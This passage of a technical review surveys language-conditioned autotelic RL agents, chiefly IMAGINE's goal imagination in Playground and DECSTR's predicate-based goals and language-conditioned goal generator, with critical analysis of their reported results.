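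Lair and colleagues removed the outside rewards. Their agent controls a simulated arm that can use two sticks to pick up two objects, and a scripted partner uses 51 sentences, such as "grasp the magnetic stick", to describe what the agent achieves. The agent turns these descriptions into goals and learns its own reward function, as in IMAGINE. But it represents a sentence by averaging ready-made vectors for its words, which ignores word order, and its reward function is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

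For comparison, Lair and colleagues gave another agent the true reward function, and that agent reached a success rate of 98%. The agent that learned its own reward function mastered the easier half of the goals just as fast, then fell behind, but eventually mastered almost all of them. It was slower because its reward function was unreliable at first, especially for newly discovered goals, which had few positive examples. For some goals, 95% of the examples were negative. Measured goal by goal, the reward function took around 80,000 episodes to become almost perfect. The average over all examples didn't show this problem because it was almost perfect from the start.

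Their agent also used descriptions to decide what to try next, whereas IMAGINE picks among its known goals at random. It gave each goal g the value

value(g) = Σ_i p(d_i | g) / n_i

where p(d_i | g) is how often the agent has recently earned description d_i while pursuing g, and n_i is how often it has heard that description in total. Goals that tend to produce rare descriptions get high values. Grabbing a cube is worth more than moving the gripper to the right, for instance, because an arm that holds a cube may go on to lift it.

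### Descriptions of whole episodes

IMAGINE's partner and reward function both use a single state, which is enough for "grow" but not for "you picked up the cat and put it down again". In *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*, Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) trained a function to predict whether a sentence is true of an episode from its full 30-step record.

An extended version of Playground's language has 2,672 descriptions. Some depend on past events. "Was grasp red chameleon" means that the hand held the chameleon earlier and has since let go, and "shake bush" depends on how the bush moved over several steps. Descriptions can also identify an object by its location, as in "grasp thing bottom of cat", or by a past location, as in "grasp thing was bottom of table". A program generated almost 57,000 episodes and listed every description that was true of each one.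 The false descriptions used in training came from the grammar, so the function that learns to match descriptions to behavior didn't have to assume a description was false because it hadn't been given.

The best models were transformers, networks that can relate every part of their input to every other part. Karch and colleagues tested them on randomly chosen sentences left out of training. The F1 score was 1.0 for simple sentences about the present, 0.96 for those about either space or time, and 0.89 for those that combined the two. Keeping the objects separate helped, as it does in IMAGINE. Models that merged all the objects at each moment into a single vector scored only 0.75 on the combined sentences.

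New combinations of words were harder. The best models could handle "red cat" when the two words had appeared in training but never together, but scores dropped and varied widely between runs for combinations such as "right of" and "was left of". When "was grasp" never appeared in training, several models scored close to zero on it. Karch and colleagues suggest that these models associated "grasp" so strongly with objects currently in the hand that adding "was" made no difference. Compressing the sentence into one vector before comparing it with the episode raised F1 on "was grasp" by 0.45 to 0.71 but lowered it on "right of" by 0.14 to 0.20.

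Karch and colleagues propose using the function as a reward, but they did not train an agent to pursue these sentences. Doing so would require giving IMAGINE's policy some memory of past events as well as a new reward function. A goal such as "was grasp red cat" depends on whether the agent has already held the cat, and the policy receives only the current state and how it differs from the starting state.

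### Judging with pretrained models

IMAGINE's agents learn what words mean only from their partner. Researchers have since used models already trained on language for parts of this process.

In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a written record of an agent's play in Craftax, a survival game, and asked which instruction the agent seemed to be following. The answers go into a store of goals, much like IMAGINE's known goals, from which the agent later draws at random. The system differs from IMAGINE in how it tests whether a goal has been achieved. A pretrained encoder turns the instruction into a vector, the system represents each step of play as a vector too, and the goal counts as achieved when the two are similar enough. The agent needs no negative examples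 to train this test, but "grasp red cat" and "grasp red dog" may have very similar vectors, so the test's accuracy depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Zhang and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes gave misleading instructions, and they added some instructions from hand-written rules.

Another approach is to check each description separately, as *AgentHER* (2026) does when it relabels the failed attempts of language-model agents. One model writes a new request that a failed attempt would have fulfilled, and a second model accepts the request only if the record of the attempt supports every claim in it.

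In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot trains on descriptions of what it did. The robot follows commands, so it isn't autotelic. If it is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead, a model that can interpret video describes what it did, and the robot trains on that description as a new command, along with the original one. The model can also report that the robot did nothing meaningful, which avoids labeling accidental movements. The model then scores videos of the other attempts at the same task against the new command, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 when the result is unclear. Removing any of these options made the method less effective. On a real robot arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same training without relabeling.

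With this kind of judge, a partner's omissions no longer create false negatives, because the system asks about each sentence instead of inferring the answer from silence. But each answer takes computation, and asking about all 192 known goals after each of IMAGINE's 96,000 episodes would take about 18 million judgments. An exhaustive partner makes these judgments unnecessary, because any known goal it doesn't mention was not achieved. Xu and colleagues need far fewer judgments because they score a group of eight attempts against a single new command, and only when most of the group has failed.

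## How known goals are recombined into new ones

Every goal the agent takes from a description is something it has already done. To get other goals, IMAGINE swaps words between known sentences using the construction grammar heuristic. The heuristic is named after a school of linguistics that treats a language as a stock of patterns with slots to fill, such as "grasp" followed by a color and an object. It uses only the words and their order, not their meanings or what the agent has seen happen.

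### Finding words that can trade places

In Colas and colleagues' pseudo-code, IMAGINE goes over the known goals in two passes. The first pass builds a list of template sentences, which starts empty. For each known goal, IMAGINE counts how many words it would have to change to turn that goal into each template. If the goal is at least two words away from every template, it becomes a new template. If it is exactly one word away from a template, IMAGINE instead records the two differing words as interchangeable. If one of those words already belongs to a set of interchangeable words, the other joins that set.

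In the second pass, IMAGINE replaces one word at a time in each template with the other words in that word's set. It then removes any sentence that is already a known goal, and the rest are the imagined goals. It repeats the procedure after each episode, since the partner may have said something new.

Suppose the agent has heard three sentences, in this order:

| Known goal | Comparison with the templates | Result |
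|---|---|---|
| grasp red lion | there are none yet | becomes a template |
| grow red lion | one word from "grasp red lion" | "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable |
| grasp green tree | two words from "grasp red lion" | becomes a template |

In the second pass, replacing "grasp" with "grow" in the first template gives "grow red lion", which the agent already knows. The same replacement in the second template gives "grow green tree", which is new.

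Now the agent also hears "grasp green lion". This differs from "grasp red lion" by one word, so "red" and "green" become interchangeable. It also differs from "grasp green tree" by one word, so "lion" and "tree" become interchangeable too. The second pass now produces "grasp red tree" as well as "grow green tree".

Two verbs, two colors and two objects make eight possible sentences. The agent knows four of them and has imagined two. The other two, "grow green lion" and "grow red tree", are missing because each differs from both templates by two words. However, the text of Colas and colleagues' paper describes a broader rule that swaps words in any known sentence. Under that rule, the agent would get both missing sentences from "grow red lion".

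The paper's list of imagined goals doesn't quite fit either version. It includes "go right top", which differs by two words from every known sentence about places. It also includes "grow blue red thing" but not "grow red blue thing", although each differs by one word from a known sentence. The program used in the paper must therefore differ in some details from the published steps. This matters little in the full language, because a single template such as "grow red lion" produces "grow red" followed by every word that is interchangeable with "lion".

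The bigger weakness is that the heuristic needs very little evidence. If the agent hears "grasp red lion" and "grasp red lamp", it treats "lion" and "lamp" as interchangeable everywhere. If it has also heard "grow red lion", it can then imagine "grow red lamp", even though lamps can't grow.

### What the heuristic produces in Playground

Colas and colleagues ran the heuristic on all the sentences their partner uses, and it produced 136 new ones. Sorting their list gives four groups:

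| Imagined goals | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable, and in the test set | 56 | grow red tree |
| Growing furniture, food or water | 56 | grow red lamp |
| Places the partner never names | 12 | go center top |
| Ungrammatical | 12 | grasp red blue thing |

Coverage, the share of test goals that the agent imagines, is 56 of 64, or 87.5%. The eight missing goals all contain "flower", a word the agent never hears. Precision is the share of imagined goals that the agent can achieve. Colas and colleagues report 45%, but 56 of 136 is 41%, and an earlier version of their paper gives 41.2%. The higher figure would be correct if they excluded the 12 ungrammatical sentences (56 of 124), but they don't say that they did.

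Some of the 80 goals that count as failures are worse than others. "Go right top" only reverses the words for a real place, and a person would understand it. "Grow red lamp" is a clear request, and an agent that has never tried it can't know that lamps don't grow. In the earlier version of the paper, agents with a goal of this kind brought food or water to the furniture in 35% of their attempts. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll.

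In the main experiments, agents start imagining goals after 6,000 of their roughly 96,000 episodes. From then on, they choose a known goal half the time and an imagined one the other half. If they choose evenly among the 136 imagined goals, they attempt each about 330 times, and about 29% of the episodes after the first 6,000 go to goals that can't be achieved.

The agents have no way to give up on a hopeless goal. For future work, Colas and colleagues suggest training several reward functions side by side and checking whether they agree. For "grow red tree", they should mostly agree, because the meaning follows from sentences the agent has heard. For "go left right", they would probably disagree, and the agent could drop the goal.

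### Success on goals nobody described

Colas and colleagues compared agents that started imagining goals early with agents that never did. They trained ten agents of each kind, using different random seeds, and had each agent try every test goal 30 times. A workshop paper on the same experiments, by Karch, Lair and colleagues (2020), *Language-Goal Imagination to Foster Creative Exploration in Deep RL*, gives the results in the most detail. The agents that imagined goals succeeded in 76% of attempts on average, against 51% for the others, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00005). Both groups did about equally well on the goals that the partner had described.

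The test goals are of five kinds, and they aren't equally hard:

| Kind of test goal | Number | Example | What the agent has heard about |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs of color and object | 4 | grasp red tree | other red things, trees in other colors |
| Unheard word | 8 | grasp any flower | no sentence with "flower" |
| Grasping animals as a category | 4 | grasp any animal | growing animals, grasping other things |
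| Grasping flies | 4 | grasp blue fly | growing flies, grasping other things |
| Growing plants and living things | 44 | grow red tree | growing animals, grasping plants |

Agents without imagination already handled new colors, "animal" and "fly" well. They could apply what they had learned from related sentences without practicing the new ones, which researchers call zero-shot generalization. Practice couldn't help with "flower" because the heuristic never produces it. In the earlier version of their paper, Colas and colleagues say that practice could improve the agents only on test goals about growing plants.

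Of the 44 goals in the last row, 40 depend on one fact about Playground, that plants grow with water but not with food. The other four use the phrase "living thing", so the agent can also satisfy them by growing an animal. The increase in success from 51% to 76% equals 16 of the 64 test goals. If the whole increase came from those 40 goals, success on them rose by about 40 percentage points. The result held up over ten seeds, so it is strong evidence that imagination helped the agents discover this fact about plants, but it is much weaker evidence that imagination would help with dozens of unrelated tasks.

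### How the agents learned to water plants

Once an agent has imagined "grow green tree", its policy has to produce some behavior for that goal. Before any practice, agents treated plants like animals. When both food and water were available, they brought food to plants about as often as water.

Food doesn't make plants grow, and the agent's reward function can detect this. For "grow" goals, the function mainly checks the change in an object's size, a check it learned from animals that also works for trees. The reward is 0 if the agent brings food to a tree, because the tree stays the same size, and 1 if it brings water, because the tree grows. As the agent practices, its policy gradually shifts from bringing food to bringing water, which Colas and colleagues call behavioral adaptation.

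Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) saw the change most clearly in agents that started imagining only halfway through training, after 48,000 episodes. These agents brought food and water equally often until then and increasingly preferred water afterward. Videos on the project's web page show an agent trying and failing to grow a plant with food, and an agent that has learned to bring water.

The partner never mentions growing trees, so the reward function has to generalize from other sentences to interpret "grow green tree" correctly. If the reward function had learned that "grow" means bringing a supply to something, it would have rewarded the agent for feeding trees, and the agent would have kept feeding them.

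The reward function makes that mistake less likely because it processes one object at a time, so it doesn't receive the position of the food when it evaluates the tree. This design is sensible, but it means that part of the agent's success came from the researchers' choices about the reward function's inputs.

The partner also helped by always including water in the scene when the goal was to grow a plant. If the one random object is equally likely to be any of the 32 types, it is food only about 3% of the time, so the agent almost never has the wrong supply to try. The test would be harder if the partner supplied food or water at random and the agent had to learn from its failures which one to use.

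### Counting what the agents do

Success rates measure what agents can do when tested. Colas and colleagues also tested whether imagination changes what agents try during training by counting "interesting interactions", meaning behavior that a human observer would consider deliberate. Examples include bringing water to a plant and bringing water to a lamp, even though the lamp doesn't grow.

The count covers the last 600 episodes at any point in training. For a set of interactions I, it is

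count(I) = Σ_(i in I) Σ_(t = 1 to 600) δ_(i,t)

where δ_(i,t) is 1 if interaction i happened in episode t, and 0 otherwise. An interaction counts even if the agent was pursuing some other goal. The researchers calculated this for three sets: interactions that match the partner's sentences, interactions that match the test goals, and an "extra" set in which the agent brings food or water to furniture or to another supply.

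Agents with imagination scored higher on the test and extra sets, and about the same on the set that matches the partner's sentences. The earlier version of the paper used a related score in which an interaction counts less the more often the agent has done it, and imagination raised that score too.

Some of this increase follows from the setup. If agents choose evenly among their imagined goals, about 16% of their episodes have a goal of growing plants or living things, and about 21% have a goal of growing furniture or supplies. We would therefore expect them to bring water to plants and lamps more often than agents that never had such goals. The count does show that imagined goals affect behavior, even though agents have never heard those sentences. It can't show that the extra behavior is useful, and attempts to grow furniture can't succeed.

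The result for the partner's own sentences is more informative, because imagining goals could have made it worse. Agents that imagine goals spend only half as many episodes on known goals, yet their count of known interactions stayed about the same. Hindsight relabeling probably helps, because an agent that sets out to grow a lamp may grasp a red cat on the way and learn from that too.

### Better and worse sources of goals

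Coverage and precision could matter in different ways, so the researchers replaced the heuristic with four variants. Each produces goals at the same pace as the heuristic but changes which goals the agent gets.

The low-coverage variant randomly removes half of the heuristic's goals. The low-precision variant keeps them all and adds a string of random words for every imagined goal that isn't in the test set. An "oracle" gives the agent only test goals, including the eight with "flower". The last variant replaces every imagined goal with random words. Random strings are nearly always nonsense, because the 49 different words in the partner's sentences can form almost 118,000 three-word strings, and fewer than 250 of these describe something an agent can do. The table's coverage and precision figures come from the workshop paper by Karch and colleagues.

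| Source of new goals | Coverage | Precision | Success on test goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 87% | 45% | higher than without imagination |
| Low coverage | 44% | 45% | higher than without imagination |
| Low precision | 87% | 30% | not significantly different from no imagination |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | about the same as the heuristic |
| Random words | about 0% | about 0% | not significantly different from no imagination |

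Extra goals made of random words did not help. This rules out the explanation that extra goals help merely by adding noise to training, which can improve how well a neural network generalizes. Replacing the sentence vectors with random numbers also had no significant effect.

Halving coverage did little harm. Karch and colleagues compared the plant-growing goals that low-coverage agents had imagined with those they hadn't. Success rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, and both were higher than those of agents without imagination. An agent that has practiced "grow red tree" evidently gets better at "grow blue rose" without ever imagining that goal. This fits the idea that the agents had one main thing to learn about plants and could learn it from half of the goals.

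The effect of lower precision is harder to explain. If agents choose evenly among their imagined goals, the heuristic gives them achievable imagined goals in about 21% of episodes, and the low-precision variant reduces this to about 15%. That loss of practice seems too small to eliminate the benefit, particularly since the oracle raises the share to 50% and did no better than the heuristic. Meaningless goals may also do harm when the agent relabels its past experience, because it considers imagined goals as well as known ones. If the reward function wrongly accepts a meaningless goal as achieved, the policy trains on a false success. The published results don't show whether this happened. A non-significant difference with ten seeds also doesn't prove that the low-precision agents gained nothing.

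In the exploration counts, agents with low precision or random words had fewer interactions matching the partner's sentences than agents without imagination. The researchers attribute this to meaningless goals, which left the agents less time for meaningful ones. The oracle produced the most interactions matching the test goals but no increase in the extra set, because it never generated goals such as growing a lamp. The agents' attempts to grow furniture therefore came from the heuristic's mistakes. None of these surprising combinations work in Playground, but trying them could be valuable in a world where some do.

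Low-coverage agents had more interactions matching the test goals than agents with the full heuristic, although they imagined only half as many of those goals. Colas and colleagues think that the low-coverage agents learned each goal better because they had more time to practice it. They conclude that agents should choose goals by learning progress, favoring those on which they are currently improving. Such an agent could also stop trying to grow lamps once it detected that it was making no progress.

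### Imagination needs a policy that can generalize

All these agents have a policy that processes objects one at a time. Colas and colleagues repeated the comparison with a flat policy but kept the object-by-object reward function, so both kinds of agent were equally well equipped to judge their own success.

| Policy | Test success with imagination | Test success without imagination |
|---|---|---|
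| Object by object | 76% | 51% |
| Flat | 15% | 17% |

Imagination made no significant difference to agents with a flat policy (p = 0.66) and didn't increase their exploration. These agents were poor even at the goals that the partner had described, so they had little skill to carry over to new ones. An agent can learn to water a tree by trial and error only if it sometimes brings water to the tree. The object-by-object policy brought water to the tree from the start because it treated the tree like an animal.

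Good imagination therefore isn't enough by itself. The sentence "grow green tree" is available to both kinds of agent, but only one can make use of it. The flat policy may fail to benefit because it generalizes badly to new sentences or because it is poor at the basic skills, and the comparison doesn't show which. Testing that would require training a flat policy for much longer, until it was as good at the known goals as the other policy.

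### Why judging is easier than doing

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Colas and colleagues' paper, suggested that imagination works because a reward function that generalizes is easier to learn than a policy that does. The agent can then use the reward function, which generalizes better, to train the policy.

Growing plants fits this explanation. The agent can judge whether a tree has grown just by comparing its current size with its earlier size, but to make it grow, the agent has to know about water, find it and carry it to the tree. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers agreed with the main point, writing that agents can imagine goals as long as their reward function can extend the meaning of known goals to new ones.

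The method should therefore help when success looks similar across many situations but takes different actions to achieve, as growing does. It shouldn't help when judging success is as hard as achieving it, or when the agent misjudges success. On average, the reward function was only moderately reliable on test sentences, and its reliability varied a lot between runs, so agents in a more complicated world might often practice the wrong thing without detecting the mistake.

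The same reviewer wanted to see the trained agents use their skills for something else, such as a related task. The tests use new scenes and sentences, but only in Playground and with the same three verbs. An agent that had learned more about its world through imagination should also learn a new task faster, but none of the paper's experiments test this. The researchers replied that imagination could be combined with methods for planning longer tasks, and left that for future work.

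### A small language made for the purpose

Several reviewers of Colas and colleagues' paper thought Playground was too simple. The conference's summary of the reviews calls it "quite simplistic" and says a richer grammar would have improved the work, but that the results were interesting enough to accept. One reviewer suggested trying the method in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, to help other researchers decide whether to use it. This reviewer still clearly recommended the paper and, after reading the team's reply, wrote that this extension wasn't necessary.

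The researchers defended the small language as a way to control the experiment. With a few hundred goals, they could list everything the agent might imagine, measure coverage exactly and repeat each condition ten times. This defense is fair for the experiments on coverage and precision, which would be very hard to do in ordinary English. They also pointed out that Playground has kinds of interaction that existing environments lacked, such as growth that depends on an object's category.

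It is a weaker defense of the heuristic itself, because the heuristic suits Playground's language unusually well. The partner uses no synonyms, nearly every sentence has three words, and each position has its own kind of word. Ordinary speech has none of these properties. If a person said "grab the light cup" and later "grab the red cup", the heuristic would treat "light" and "red" as interchangeable, and would then turn the description "turn on the light" into the goal "turn on the red". People also describe the same action in sentences of different lengths, which the heuristic can't match word by word.

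Another reviewer asked whether someone would have to build a new grammar for every new setting. The heuristic doesn't strictly need one, because it works out which words are interchangeable from the sentences it receives. But those sentences have to be regular enough, and here the researchers' own grammar made them regular. The researchers replied that similar word-swapping methods had already produced useful extra training data for language-processing systems, in more complex language than Playground's. They also suggested translating realistic language into a simpler form before recombining it. Both ideas are plausible, but extra training data for a language system is easier to generate than goals for an agent. A strange sentence gives a language system one bad example, while an agent may spend hundreds of episodes trying to make it true.

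There is also some disagreement about how new the imagined goals are. Colas and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution", meaning outside the range of the agent's experience. A reviewer objected that this depends on how past experience is modeled. "Grow green tree" is new compared with a list of sentences the agent has heard, but ordinary under a model that has learned that verbs, colors and objects combine freely. The researchers replied that the test goals use familiar words in unfamiliar combinations, which is true of all of them except those with "flower". So the heuristic takes the agent beyond what it has done, but only to new combinations of words its partner has already used.

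The code for IMAGINE and Playground is public, so others can run the missing tests. The most useful test would keep the same heuristic but change Playground so that the new combinations depend on many separate facts. For example, some plants could need food, some furniture could grow and some animals could refuse water. An agent could then no longer improve on most of the test goals by learning one rule, which would make the benefit of imagining many different goals easier to measure.

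## Learning skills first and attaching descriptions later

An IMAGINE agent has no meaningful goals until its partner has described something. Infants, however, act with purpose before they understand words. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent that learns in that order. It first teaches itself to reach goals that involve no language. A partner then describes what it does, and the agent learns which goals fit each sentence. After that, it can also follow requests. The researchers call this the Language-Goal-Behavior architecture because a sentence leads to a goal and the goal leads to behavior. In IMAGINE, the sentence itself is the goal and goes straight into the policy.

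Their agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm at a table with a red, a green and a blue block.

### Goals made of nine facts

DECSTR's goals use two predicates, "close" and "above", each of which is either true or false of a pair of blocks. Three blocks give three values for "close" and six for "above", because the order of the blocks in a pair matters only for "above". These nine values, written as 1s and 0s, form a semantic configuration. For instance, 111000100 means that all three blocks are close together and blue is above red. Hand-written code computes the values using fixed thresholds, according to *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper on the same method. Two blocks count as close, for example, if the distance between them is below a set limit.

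Nine facts allow 512 combinations, but most are physically impossible, and the arm can reach only 35. Of these, eight have every block on the table, 21 have a stack of two or a pyramid, and six are towers of three. Nobody tells the agent which ones are possible. Whenever an episode ends in a new configuration, the agent adds it to its list of goals. It later chooses goals from this list and earns a reward when all nine facts match the chosen goal.

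Hindsight relabeling is simple in DECSTR because the code that computes the nine facts turns any state into a goal that the state satisfies. DECSTR can therefore relabel its episodes correctly without a partner, while IMAGINE's agent relies on a reward function that it is still learning.

The partner helps during this phase without speaking. After the first 240,000 episodes, it starts 21% of episodes with a stack of two and 9% with a stack of three, and it puts a block in the gripper half the time. The agents had found all 35 configurations by about that point, so the help improved their practice rather than giving them new goals. Agents without this help did significantly worse.

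### Choosing goals by learning progress

Where IMAGINE picks goals at random, DECSTR favors those on which its performance is changing. It sorts the configurations it knows into five equal groups by when it first found them, because easy ones tend to turn up first. In a tenth of its episodes it tests itself on a random known configuration, and it keeps the last 1,800 results for each group. Its competence C is the success rate over the more recent half of these results, and its learning progress LP is C minus the success rate over the older half. It then chooses group i with probability

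P_i = (1 − C_i)|LP_i| / Σ_j (1 − C_j)|LP_j|

Suppose success has risen from 40% to 60% in one group, fallen from 60% to 50% in another, risen from 94% to 95% in a third, and stayed the same in the other two. The agent would pick the first group 61% of the time, the second 38%, and the third less than 1%. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the change in success, the agent returns to skills it is losing. The factor 1 − C gives more weight to groups in which it still often fails. A group in which it always fails has zero probability of being picked until the self-tests show some success.

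Agents that chose their goals evenly did significantly worse. Groups the researchers made by difficulty worked no better than the automatic ones, so grouping by time of discovery seems to be good enough. DECSTR eventually mastered all 35 configurations, reaching 95% success after about 1.24 million episodes.

Five groups are enough for 35 goals but would be crude for thousands of sentences. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), an agent also chooses goals in proportion to the absolute value of its learning progress, but the agent is a language model that learns to estimate its progress on each goal. It can therefore use its progress on one goal to estimate progress on others with similar meanings.

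### Attaching sentences to configurations

Once DECSTR has learned its skills, it keeps pursuing goals while a scripted partner watches. After each episode, the partner describes one change in how the blocks are arranged. It phrases the description as a command, such as "get red above green". Each of the nine facts can become true or false, which makes 18 possible changes. The partner has 102 sentences for describing them, so it can word the same change in several ways, such as "put red on top of green" or "put green under red".

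This produces 5,000 triplets, each with a starting configuration, a sentence and a final configuration. A person who spent ten seconds on each description would need about 14 hours to provide them all.

The agent uses the triplets to train a language-conditioned goal generator. This takes a start and a sentence and produces a configuration that would make the sentence true. Usually there are many, so the generator has to be able to give different answers to the same question. It is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has two networks. During training, an encoder compresses the final configuration into a partly random code of 27 numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the configuration from that code. Both networks also receive the start and the sentence. Training minimizes

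loss = reconstruction error + 0.6 × KL

where KL measures how far the codes stray from a standard bell-curve distribution. After training, the agent no longer needs the encoder. It draws a random code from the bell curve, and the decoder turns it into a goal. Another draw may give a different goal for the same sentence.

This method requires less of the partner than IMAGINE does. The generator learns only from true descriptions, so if the partner leaves out a change, the agent doesn't take that as evidence that it didn't happen. Synonyms aren't a problem either, because two wordings of the same change lead to the same configurations. The descriptions must still be true, and Akakzia and colleagues did not test what happens when some are false.

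Adding language also takes little compute. Training the generator takes about two minutes on one processor, while learning the skills takes about three days on 24.

### Six ways to put red on green

Suppose the three blocks lie far apart on the table, and someone asks the agent to "get red above green". Six of the 35 configurations satisfy this request:

- red on green, with blue far from both
- red on green, with blue close to green only
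- red on green, with blue close to both
- a pyramid, with red resting on green and blue
- a tower with red at the top, green in the middle and blue at the bottom
- a tower with blue at the top, red in the middle and green at the bottom

If the agent draws the tower with blue at the bottom and the tower falls over, it can draw again without anyone resetting the table. It might then get the first option, which only requires putting red on green. Akakzia and colleagues call this strategy switching. When they tested all 102 sentences, agents succeeded 89% of the time on the first attempt and 99% within five. Given a series of random requests, agents completed about 15 in a row before failing. According to Colas and colleagues, the remaining failures happened when the arm had knocked blocks out of reach.

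Some of this improvement may come from simply trying again, since a second attempt at the same tower could also succeed. A comparison with an agent that had to repeat its first choice would show how much switching adds, but the researchers did not test one.

Variety was measured by giving agents each request 50 times. The agents reached 15.6 different configurations per request on average, and at least 7.8. These counts must include failures, because only six configurations satisfy a request to put one particular block on another.

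The agent can also combine requests, because it can draw repeatedly from the generator to build a set of goals for each sentence:

- "And" means the intersection of two sets. For "red above green and green above blue", only the tower with red at the top and blue at the bottom is in both.
- "Or" means the union. "Red above green or green above red" allows 12 configurations.
- "Not" means every known configuration outside the set. "Not red above green" leaves 29 of the 35.

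On 500 random combinations of this kind, agents succeeded 74% of the time on the first attempt and 94% within five. Intersections are hard because the generator may miss the only configuration that satisfies both sentences. Agents whose policies take sentences directly can learn some logical combinations, although Colas and colleagues say they can't handle any. ACTRCE's agents learned tasks that joined two goals in one sentence, but unlike DECSTR, they had to train on such sentences.

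### How well the generator handles new cases

For each pair of starting configuration and sentence, the training data contained only about a fifth of the valid final configurations (3.4 out of 16.7 on average). The researchers tested whether the generator could find the rest, and whether it worked for starting configurations and sentences missing from its training data. Precision is the share of generated goals that fit the request, and recall is the share of all fitting goals that are generated in 100 draws. The figures are averages over ten seeds.

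| What is new in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the final configurations | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| The pairing of a familiar start with a familiar sentence | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| The start | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| The sentence | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Both the start and the sentence | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The workshop paper prints the same numbers with the two columns swapped. Either way, every figure is at least 0.90.

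High recall means little by itself, because a generator that ignored the sentence and drew uniformly from all 35 configurations would find nearly all of them in 100 draws, for a recall of about 0.94. Its precision would be only about 0.48, so the high precision is the more meaningful result.

The tests are also narrow. The second and last each contain two pairs of a starting state and a sentence. The test of new sentences withholds only "put green on top of red" and "put blue far from red". The agent had already trained on "put green above red", which means the same as the first, so it had to understand a new wording of a familiar change. That is easier than understanding a change that nobody had described to it.

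The nine facts make this task much easier. A second version of the agent, whose goals were coordinates for each block, mastered the skills faster, reaching 95% success after about 710,000 episodes, but its generator was poor. Recall was never above 0.06, and the generator produced no valid goals for new sentences. With predicates, a sentence such as "get red above green" fixes one of the nine facts, and the generator only has to fill in the other eight plausibly. A generator that uses coordinates has to learn what "above" means from positions in space. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (Akakzia and Sigaud, 2022) later compared predicates with geometric goals and also found that predicates helped agents transfer skills and behave in more varied ways, provided the policy treated objects separately.

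### Comparison with an agent that uses sentences directly

To test whether the middle step helps, Akakzia and colleagues built an agent that goes straight from sentence to behavior. They kept DECSTR's learning algorithm and network design but used the 102 sentences as goals. They describe this agent as a version of IMAGINE with a perfect reward function and no imagination.

| | DECSTR | Sentences as goals |
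|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 89% | 76% |
| Success within five attempts | 99% | 76% |
| Requests completed in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Different results from 50 repeats of a request | 17.1 | 4.2 |

The last row covers only the requests that the second agent could fulfill. That agent always moved blocks together or apart when asked but never learned to stack them. Because 24 of the 102 sentences ask for stacking, it scored 76% (78 of 102), and more attempts didn't help.

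However, the comparison may not be fair. The researchers report training the second agent for 14,000 episodes, about 1% of what DECSTR needed to reach 95% success. If that figure isn't a misprint, the agent may have failed at stacking because it practiced too little. The difference in variety is more convincing, because it holds for requests that both agents could fulfill. An agent that gets its reward as soon as the red block is close to the green one has no reason to learn a dozen other ways to do so.

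### What the words can no longer do

In IMAGINE, descriptions change what the agent practices, which is how it learned to water plants. DECSTR finishes practicing before the partner speaks, so a sentence can only select from skills the agent already has. Because it learns these skills independently of language, the agent can practice without waiting for a partner, and adapting it to another language would require only a new set of descriptions and a new generator.

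The engineer's predicates limit which goals the agent can have. If someone asks it to "put red to the left of green", none of the nine facts can express the request. The agent has never tried to tell left from right, so more descriptions wouldn't help. An engineer would have to add a predicate and train the skills again. Akakzia and colleagues accept that predicates have to suit the setting, but argue that choosing them takes less work and knowledge than listing every goal and writing a reward function for each. This argument is persuasive for blocks, where two predicates give 35 goals. A kitchen would need many more predicates, and someone would have to write code to check each one.

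Each DECSTR goal also has to specify all nine facts. The agent can't practice putting red on green without also specifying where blue goes, although people usually want only part of a scene to change. Akakzia and colleagues left such partial goals to future work. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes a policy that takes as input a test for success, which a person still has to supply. Without retraining, the same policy can pursue goals about a cube's position, its rotation or the position of the robot's gripper, though it struggles when a goal specifies the cube's full pose.

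### Learning the predicates

The same group's next agent, in *Help Me Explore*, still used hand-coded predicates, and Sigaud and colleagues list language learning among the abilities it lacks. Other researchers have since built systems that learn predicates. In *InterPreT* (2024), a robot learns them from a person's comments as it works, and in simulation it acquired all the predicates it needed within 20 steps. The person's words therefore determine which distinctions the robot can make, as they do in IMAGINE. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) and *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) use pretrained models to help learn predicates.

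A robot can also find predicates without any words. Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Symbolic Manipulation Planning with Discovered Object and Relational Predicates*, had a simulated arm pick up and put down blocks at random, and trained a network on 160,000 of these actions to predict how each block would move. The network had to predict using one yes-or-no symbol per block and three yes-or-no relations per pair, so it learned distinctions that affect what happens. The researchers turned these distinctions into rules for a standard planning program. In one demonstration, the program found a plan for eight blocks, although the network had trained on scenes with two to four.

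These predicates have no names, so a partner's descriptions could in principle attach words to them, as in DECSTR, but the researchers did not try this. Their robot isn't autotelic, because it plans for goals the experimenters set. They intend to have it use its rules to look for new states and effects, which would bring it closer to choosing goals in terms it had worked out itself.

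## When the agent learns to describe itself

An agent that could describe its own behavior would need a partner only while it was learning to do so. After that, it could name its own achievements, add them to its goals and relabel its episodes. In 2022, Colas and colleagues proposed "Vygotskian" agents with this aim.

### From social speech to inner speech

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates internalization with counting. A child first counts aloud with an adult's help and later counts alone in her head. Help that began as social speech becomes private speech, which the child says aloud to herself, and then silent inner speech. In effect, the child has built a model of the adult that she can consult when the adult isn't there.

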